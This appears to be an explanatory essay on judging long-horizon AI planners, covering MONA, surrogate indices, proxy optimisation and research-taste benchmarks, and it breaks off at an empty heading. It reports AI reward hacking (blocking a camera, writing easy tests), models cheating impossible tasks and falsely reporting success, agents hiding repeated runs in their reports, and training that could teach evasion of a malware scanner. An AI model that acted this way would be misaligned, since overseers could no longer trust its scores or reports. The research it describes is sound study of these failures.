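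Stopping the simulation early isn't a solution, because late consequences then drop out of the score. Liang and colleagues give a limit on this error. If the benefit in each period lies between *r*min and *r*max, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after period *N* changes the estimated difference between two courses of action by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ).

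If γ is 0.95 a year and consequences continue indefinitely, stopping a simulation after year two can leave out up to 86% of the largest possible difference between two strategies. Stopping after year ten can still leave out up to 57%. The formula covers only the error from stopping early. A longer simulation reduces that error but gives mistakes about renewal rates more time to grow. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

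### Real results over many steps

Real outcomes contain no simulator errors, and a system that learns from them can discover strategies that no evaluator would have thought of. The standard example is move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game.

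In Go, the program was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. A company's measured profit is a less reliable reward. If a planner does well with a strategy nobody understands, the overseer may be unable to tell whether the strategy is brilliant or distorts the measurement.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on *multi-step reward hacking*, a distortion that requires at least two actions to produce the high score. For example, in year one a planner might recommend a new way of allocating repair costs, and in year three it might recommend expanding the division that looks profitable under the new accounts. A director could approve each recommendation without noticing the connection.

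Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards this pair of actions because the first gets credit for what the second earns. When the planner takes action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*, ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + γ*r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces all the later terms with one:

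*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the future, made without seeing what the action led to. The reward for the change to the accounts therefore depends only on what the overseer thinks of it in year one. The overseer doesn't have to suspect a trick. If they see no good reason for the change, the planner has nothing to gain by recommending it, even if it would have been rewarded in year three.

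In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, for example by giving them all the same answer. If the problem is to recognise isosceles triangles and every test uses one, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

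MONA used the same rewards, but the marks for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote its tests. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model also wrote easy tests during MONA training, but the training did not reinforce them.

In another experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. The game ended when a camera detected a box going into the hole. Each box in the hole earned one point, so the program could earn two by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated rates for the two methods from the original experiment's released data. He also ran a small trial in which a learned overseer gave the approval. The overseer was a pair of simple classifiers that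 estimated how likely each move was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the camera-blocking trick.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect overseer | MONA, learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The overseer in the middle column was perfect because the experimenters had already solved the game and could calculate the value of every move. Nobody can do that for a business strategy, so the last column, with its learned overseer, is more interesting. Its results are hard to interpret because the program trained for about 1/650 as long, Heath ran most settings only once, and a program that fails at the whole task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath thinks it probably needed more training. In a full-length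 run, the learned overseer might catch up with the perfect one, or the trick might come back.

### Approval that looks at outcomes

An overseer who tries to improve *A* by checking what actually happens can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in a third experiment, where a second, frozen model finished the task after each action and the action's approval depended on the result. Reward hacking returned because the model in training learned to choose actions that led the frozen model to complete the hack inadvertently.

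Farquhar and colleagues order the possible sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest option, the overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to carry out the rest of the plan. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the step will be if the planner continues, and they expect this will often be the right choice. The next option is to have a research team or a prediction market make the prediction, and the one after that is to simulate the outcome. In the last option, the overseer waits for the real result and scores every step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

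Prediction markets are a sensible improvement, but they can bring back the same problem. Traders might notice that a plan's new accounts will make a division look profitable in year three, and bet on high reported profits. The overseer would see the price rise and reward the planner for a trick the overseer still doesn't understand.

On this scale, Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight is fairly close to the dangerous end. In commenting on that work, Farquhar and colleagues treat telling users what they want to hear as a single-step problem, which they would rather solve with better oversight than by showing evaluators outcomes.

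The two sets of results are compatible because they used different final scores. In the shop, the score correctly measured whether the customer got a suitable product, so the chatbot gained nothing by steering people towards bad purchases. In the experiment with the frozen model, the score rewarded something the designers didn't want, and seeing the outcome only made that reward easier to get. Hindsight therefore helps when the outcome measure is sound and the evaluator's expectations are unreliable. For the pump maker, both the measure and the expectations are doubtful, because a planner can find ways to make reported profit overstate how well the business is doing, and directors can be too hopeful about year seven.

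### What MONA gives up

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that they give up plans that are very good but that nobody can follow. A system trained this way would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseer would have marked it down.

The system can still work faster than people, and it can propose a new idea and explain why it would work, so the loss is smaller than it may seem. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if *A* is the exact value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. A commenter on the post wondered whether an overseer could do as well by choosing the actions itself. One of the researchers replied that performance on the held-back tests rose during training, so the model was learning something useful. But the researchers had told that model to program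 badly, to leave room for improvement, and had not told the model scoring its tests to do the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show a planner outperforming its overseer.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often incomprehensible strategies are bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good one gains the company £2 million and a bad one loses it £30 million. If a share *q* of them are bad, accepting them all gains on average, in millions of pounds,

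2 × (1 − *q*) − 30 × *q* = 2 − 32*q*,

which is negative once *q* exceeds about 6%. The board can't estimate *q* by inspecting the strategies, because these are the ones it can't understand, and it has few past results to go on.

It is hard to persuade developers to use MONA because it lowers the score they can see in order to prevent harms they may not see. A developer that has noticed no such harms could reasonably spend the money on other precautions instead, such as a weaker planner or closer monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues partly agree. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

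The MONA researchers also argue against relying on monitoring for much longer. In their example, a system that learns to make money sends ransomware by email, and a scanner catches it. If the developers penalise the system whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't encourage this, since compressing the code wouldn't look more useful to the overseer. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive.

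MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer, until a penalty for long programs removed the incentive. A planner can likewise gain approval in a single step by making its recommendation sound better than it is, as Liang and colleagues found in the shop. Commenters on the blog post had a similar worry that the system would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. One reply gave the example of booking a restaurant, where the overseer might approve a click on the wrong link but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. However, a director who approves the wrong service contract may not discover the mistake for seven years.

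The steps also have to be small enough to judge and too small to do serious damage alone. Some single steps, such as closing a factory, are too large. MONA removes a reason for training to produce multi-step tricks, but doesn't guarantee that they never appear. A system that has acquired its own goals may plan for the future even though its training never rewarded it for doing so.

### Training on quick tasks

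The supplier could avoid scoring ten-year strategies by training the planner on price changes, stock orders and advertising campaigns, which show results within weeks, and then asking it for a long strategy. A related idea, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, is to train a system on tasks that people can grade so that it also does well on tasks they can't.

Quick tasks may not distinguish the behaviour the supplier wants from something similar. Suppose one planner has learned to do what is good for the company and another has learned to raise profit over the next three months. If their choices differ in 1 training task out of 200, a set of 10,000 tasks contains about 50 that favour the first planner. But if their choices never differ within three months, even a million tasks won't separate them. The second planner might then cut maintenance to improve early profits when asked for a ten-year strategy.

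There is some evidence that good behaviour can carry over. Liang and colleagues trained their models only on shopping conversations and tested whether they made up information when answering other kinds of question. Average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight, but was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The gain was modest, and the new questions were also ones that people could grade at once.

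Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), working through the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a research training programme, looked for conditions in which carry-over fails. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tried to get language models to judge correctly whether statements were true without giving them answers to the hard questions. In one method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. Other methods used no correct answers and looked for judgements that were consistent with each other.

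In some tests, the researchers added a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth. They gave the models two solutions to a mathematics problem and had a character in the prompt agree with a randomly chosen one. Performance fell, and it fell most for the features that stood out most to the model. When the researchers asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A planner trained on quick tasks could make the same kind of mistake by judging a plan on whether it looks like a successful quarterly plan rather than on whether it will work.

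Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but many methods were at least as confident about the opinions. One marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Similarly, a system that learned from questions with definite answers may give a definite answer about the rival's decision in year six, even if nobody knows what that decision will be.

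Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining training on easy questions with the methods that use no answers. Both sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable across all the tests. The models were fairly small (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models that reason at length may do better. The researchers didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on easy tasks, and their experiments concerned judging statements, which is only part of writing a strategy.

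The researchers could see these failures because they had kept the correct answers. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that without such answers, an inadequate method may give no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically. A board using a planner trained on quick tasks would likewise have no correct answers to check its ten-year strategies against.

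Bowkis and colleagues made a similar argument two months later about AI systems that do safety research. Since nobody can score performance on the tasks that matter, developers who rely on carry-over have to predict how a system will generalise, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as an open research problem. They also cite developers' tests that gave coding models impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Although newer models have since replaced both, the results suggest that a system trained on clearly scored work may learn to pursue the score, even when it can't do the work.

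The supplier can test in stages whether training on short-term decisions carries over to longer-term ones. It could train a planner on decisions that show results within a month, then check it on decisions that take three months and on ones that take a year. If performance held up at each stage, the supplier would have some reason to trust the planner slightly beyond a year. If performance fell sharply between three months and a year, the supplier would know not to use the planner for ten-year strategies. Success at one year would still leave the other nine years unchecked, unless something the company can measure in the first year, such as the renewal rate, predicts the later results well enough.

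## Early indicators used in place of distant outcomes

An *early indicator* is a quantity that people measure soon and use in place of a distant outcome. If 92% of a pump maker's customers renew their service contracts after a year, the directors may take that renewal rate as a sign that the contracts will still make money in year ten. Cancer researchers similarly use tumour size when they can't wait to see how long patients live.

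One indicator can easily mislead, so economists combine several. The method in Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), *The Surrogate Index*, needs two sets of records. The first comes from a recent experiment and shows who received a treatment and how they did soon afterwards. The second is older and includes both early indicators and long-term outcomes, but needn't say who was treated. The calculation has three steps:

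1. In the older records, fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the early indicators and people's background.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average index from the treated group's average. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' scores by 4 points in mathematics and 2 in reading. If each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance, the estimated effect on the chance of finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

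### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers had followed both groups for nine years, and the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters.

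Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. Their older records covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
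| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside's program encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its large early gains faded. After six quarters, an analyst who expected the effect so far to last would have estimated it at 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure. The index of early indicators came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before that figure could be measured.

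The result is impressive, but the test was easier than the pump maker's problem. The long-term outcome is an average that includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. Athey and colleagues could also see afterwards that six quarters were enough. An analyst who stopped at three would have estimated 4.2 points, with a small standard error and no sign that the figure was too low. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that others know which indicators to use and how long to wait.

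### The assumption behind the index

The index works only if the early indicators capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Let *W* be whether a person received the treatment, *S* their early indicators, *X* their background and *Y* their long-term outcome. The *surrogacy assumption*, which Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is

P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*).

The method assumes that, once a person's indicators and background are known, knowing whether they were treated does not help predict the outcome. Two people with the same background and the same indicators over the first six quarters must have the same prospects, even if only one of them went through the programme. The method also requires the indicators to predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of records.

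Researchers normally can't test the surrogacy assumption, because neither set of records contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues could test it because they had the outcomes they had withheld from the estimate. With indicators from three calendar quarters, the treatment still helped to predict employment, which violates the assumption. With six quarters, the treatment no longer detectably improved the prediction. The relationship between indicators and outcomes still differed slightly between the two sets of records, but the estimate was close anyway.

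The estimate depends mostly on the assumption. Without it, Athey and colleagues found that six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 percentage points to a rise of 12.4.

### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which a chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into a much more dangerous rhythm disturbance. It seemed reasonable that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

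The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those who responded, with 80–90% of their abnormal beats suppressed, according to 2 Minute Medicine. They then assigned these patients at random to a drug or a placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, over an average of ten months:

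| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs improved the indicator, but 8.3% of the patients who took them died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. The surrogacy assumption was false because the drugs also affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. Patients whose heartbeat was steady because of the drugs had worse prospects than those who had a steady heartbeat without them.

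Adding more indicators might not have helped. The investigators found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks or several other non-fatal problems. When they published these results in 1991, they still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

The danger was partly foreseeable. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease. Those data were a reason to run the trial, but they couldn't show whether the benefit of fewer extra heartbeats would outweigh the harm.

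Such reversals seem to be uncommon, at least in online businesses. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But some reversals take longer than two months to appear. When Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking of some users' posts, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

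### When a planner optimises the indicator

Older records describe plans that people chose in ordinary ways. A capable planner that has to raise first-year renewals will look for any method that does so, including ones that are rare in those records.

Suppose the directors have records of 100 service businesses with high first-year renewal rates (the figures here are invented). In 95 businesses, customers stayed because the service was good, and 80% of those businesses made money over ten years. The other five used contracts that renewed automatically and charged a large fee for leaving in the first three years. Their customers left as soon as they could, so only one of the five made money. Among businesses with low first-year renewal rates, 40% made money.

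| Why renewals were high | Share that make money | Number in the old records | Number among the planner's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 80% | 95 | 10 |
| A fee for leaving | 20% | 5 | 90 |
| Total that make money | | 77 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

In the old records, 77% of businesses with high renewals made money. A fee raises renewals more cheaply than good service does, so the planner proposes a fee nine times out of ten. A business with high renewals now has a 26% chance of making money, which is lower than the old figure for businesses with low renewals. Neither method has become less profitable. The correlation reversed because the planner chose a different mix of plans, which it could do without any intention to mislead.

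A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described the same problem. A platform might learn from past experiments that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, then start sending users a notification every seventh day. Activity after 7 days would rise, but the platform would have no reason to expect it to still predict activity after 60 days.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving under which the indicator correlates with the true goal. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the indicator does worse on the true goal than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars behave roughly as human drivers do. That correlation broke down under optimisation, as did the correlations in simulations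 of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation and in the training of a language model.

An overseer can't rely on a falling correlation between an early indicator and the final outcome as a warning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards in four simulated environments and found that reward hacking could occur while it was still clearly positive. A pump maker could check every year that businesses with higher renewals tend to earn more, and still adopt strategies that earn less than its old ones.

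Optimising an indicator doesn't always ruin it. If a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve, then on average half of any unusually high score reflects true value, so choosing the highest-scoring plan is still sensible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results suggesting that the danger depends on which of the two has more extreme values. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Renewals may follow this pattern, because good service can raise them only so far, while a harsh enough contract can keep almost everyone for a year.

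*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that a business policy chosen with a surrogate index performed well on revenue over 18 months, while one chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. A capable AI planner would probably be much more inventive than the method used to choose these policies, so the result is better evidence for combining indicators well than for letting a planner optimise them freely.

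Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting how far a system can move from the base policy by subtracting a penalty when it reaches situations that the base policy rarely reaches. The penalty can be smaller when the indicator's original correlation with the goal is stronger. This method improved results on the true goal in all their environments. For the pump maker, it would mean preferring strategies similar to those in the records, which would exclude many tricks but also many good new ideas.

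### Direct feedback and safe feedback

An overseer could try a plan and observe what happens instead of relying on indicators, but this may be dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but by then it may have killed them. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from a person.

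Griffin argues that people who want more productive AI systems have a fairly smooth range of options. They could train a system to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, then by raising the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and carries more financial and legal risk than the last, but even a careless company could survive several rounds of the riskiest one.

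AI safety research may have no early tests that are both safe and informative. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. Safe substitutes, such as asking people whether a piece of research looks good, may reveal little about whether it works. Bowkis and colleagues adopt this argument from Griffin and add that researchers must then judge how much each indirect test reveals about the system's real behaviour, and that this judgement is also hard to check.

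Drug development faces the same trade-off and still makes progress, because researchers test drugs in stages. The heart trial planned to enrol 4,400 patients, according to the trial record published by Veeva, but the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide in April 1989, less than two years after the trial began. Of the patients on these drugs, 63 died, about 37 more than would have died at the placebo group's death rate. If doctors had given the drugs to 100,000 similar patients, the same difference in death rates would have meant about 4,800 extra deaths within ten months.

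This weakens any argument that the trade-off alone makes safety research impossible. But drug trials have advantages that some other tests lack. They involve many similar patients, a bad result in one patient doesn't harm the others, and investigators can stop the trial. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI system might be able to prevent its developers from stopping it.

For less dangerous behaviour, AI developers have safe and fairly direct feedback. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays earlier conversations using an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. After release, researchers compare the predicted rates with the real ones. The Decoder reports that for GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any real usage. When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation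 correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts.

The method is weaker for systems that use tools, because their behaviour depends on files and networks that are hard to reproduce. It can also miss rare problems. In a related study, OpenAI used about 100,000 public conversations. A problem that occurs once in a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

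Researchers can also score some safety research quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weaker model, and 1 meant matching the results of training on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a much larger production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct.

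Griffin's claim therefore seems too strong for misbehaviour that developers can observe and correct, but plausible for systems that could escape correction. Much depends on how similar each generation of AI is to the last. A reader of Griffin's post was reassured by the small gaps in ability between successive models. If those gaps stay small, experience with one model may be a useful trial for the next, as long as the next can't do serious harm that the previous one couldn't.

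The pump maker could also offer service contracts in one region first. This would limit its losses but wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. The heart trial produced results quickly because the drugs killed people within months. If the deaths had taken ten years to occur, a small trial would have taken just as long to reveal them.

### What AI assistance can add

An AI assistant can measure many more indicators than a person could. It could read every service report and customer email to see how quickly engineers arrive, how often the same fault returns and which customers have asked a rival for a price. Measuring more indicators makes it more likely that everything important about the plan shows up in at least one of them.

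Several indicators are harder to game than one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once, and their best methods also improved results on a test they had never seen. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over to the unseen test. Because the unseen tests also gave quick results, this is limited evidence about outcomes that take years.

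Sigerson and colleagues note that using experiments alone to learn how to weigh early indicators takes at least as many long-run experiments as there are indicators. A company with results from eight past experiments can't learn weights for forty indicators this way, however quickly its AI assistant works. It could use ordinary business records instead, but customers who renew may differ in many ways from those who leave. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

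An assistant can quickly check whether an indicator worked in the past. It could find service businesses that started more than ten years ago, reconstruct their first-year figures and compare them with what happened later. It could then look for ways to raise renewals without raising profit, and would probably notice that charging customers a fee for leaving is one of them.

Once the directors know about the fee, they can treat it as another indicator and look only at the five businesses that charged one. One of the five made money, so the usual 95% interval for the chance of success runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the planner invents a contract that no company has tried, there are no past cases. The assistant can argue about such a contract or simulate its results, but it can't supply an observed long-term outcome. It might sensibly suggest watching renewals among customers who can leave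 without paying, but under a contract with a three-year fee, no customer can do that until year four.

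## Judging research programmes before the research is done

The earliest indicator for a research programme is expert opinion of the proposal. Suppose the pump maker's planner also recommends ten years of research on seals that survive in salt water. The board can ask engineers whether the ideas look promising. Research funders routinely make such judgements but seldom learn how the proposals they rejected would have turned out.

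Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random, so that poorly rated ideas were tested too. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models without knowing whether a researcher or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced them. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea (19 came from people and 24 from the AI system), spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on it. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the finished projects on the same ten-point scales.

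| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. The new ranking could be due to chance, because with only 43 ideas none of the differences in the final scores is statistically significant. However, the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further than the human ideas' did, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. The AI ideas' results therefore didn't justify their early lead. For individual ideas, too, the rating beforehand mostly predicted the rating afterwards only weakly.

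Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers who saw the results complained about weak performance, missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements. Only an experiment could reveal the weak performance, but a careful reader might have noticed either of the other problems in the proposal. The AI ideas' novelty scores also fell by a full point, although running an experiment can't make an idea less new. So some of the drop in scores was probably foreseeable, and a good AI critic might have warned the reviewers.

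The model that produced these ideas is now old. A current model might propose better ideas, and might also write proposals that appeal more to reviewers. The final scores were still opinions about short papers, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would find the methods useful five years later.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past research to estimate whether an idea will work, which would save the effort of trying it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well existing models can do this for single experiments. It asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments that people and AI systems had already run. The models could see a description of each experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same project.

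Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in that project. If scores usually moved by 2 points, a prediction that was off by 1 point counted as an error of 0.5. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an average error of 0.608. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the lowest achievable error is at least 0.211, and the best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that minimum.

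The researchers found the lower limit on forecasting error by running 24 of the experiments nine more times each. The results varied even though the instructions hadn't changed, because training a model involves chance, and no forecaster could predict that variation. Repeating short experiments therefore lets researchers measure how much of a forecaster's error is avoidable. This is very hard to do for long-range forecasts about politics or business, because nobody can rerun events such as the pump maker's next ten years.

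If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This would let an overseer skip many experiments with predictable results. It would be less helpful for an unusual proposal, since the models in this test could learn from several earlier results on the same task.

Whole proposals are harder to test because few people carry out proposals they expect to fail. Researchers have tried three substitutes for the real outcome:

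- **Expert preference.** Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements first, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. With 92 pairs, the usual 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing.
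- **Publication.** Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, had models sort proposals for management research into four levels of quality. Eleven leading models barely beat chance. Models trained on journals' past decisions did better than those models and better than human experts.
- **What a field did next.** Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse at matching the specific approaches.

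All three tests reward a model for agreeing with researchers, even when the researchers are wrong. In 1880, a model that shared physicists' enthusiasm for the luminiferous aether would have scored well on all of them. The tests are still useful to a board that wants a cheap substitute for an expert panel, but they don't measure whether the panel is right.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* mainly tests how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data, and scores the solutions. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate AI system writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results before choosing another experiment. The model can use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same tasks, chip time and coding system, and compared each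 model with the best expert on each task.

The main measure of efficiency is computing time, so a model that reaches a score in 20 hours is twice as efficient as an expert who needs 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final solutions has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

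This is strong evidence that models can choose experiments well when they can see a reliable score. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts could also see their scores, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against people working under the same conditions. Even so, a planner's record on problems with clear scores may overstate how well it would plan a ten-year programme, for which nobody can supply such a score.

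None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a major component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the tasks probably didn't require one. The strongest human researchers had one advantage over the AI in that they first measured how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

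An AI system can also exploit chance variation to make its work look better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

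Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Their working notes showed that both models had recognised the repetition would inflate their scores. A board that read only the reports would have had little reason to suspect a problem, but an overseer with access to the notes could find it. The board could also ask for a count of all the runs and have someone else repeat the best one.

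Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work too. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on tasks that included planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the group's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so a board can't assume a model with excellent benchmark scores will plan research to a professional standard.

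### Why a ten-year agenda is harder to check

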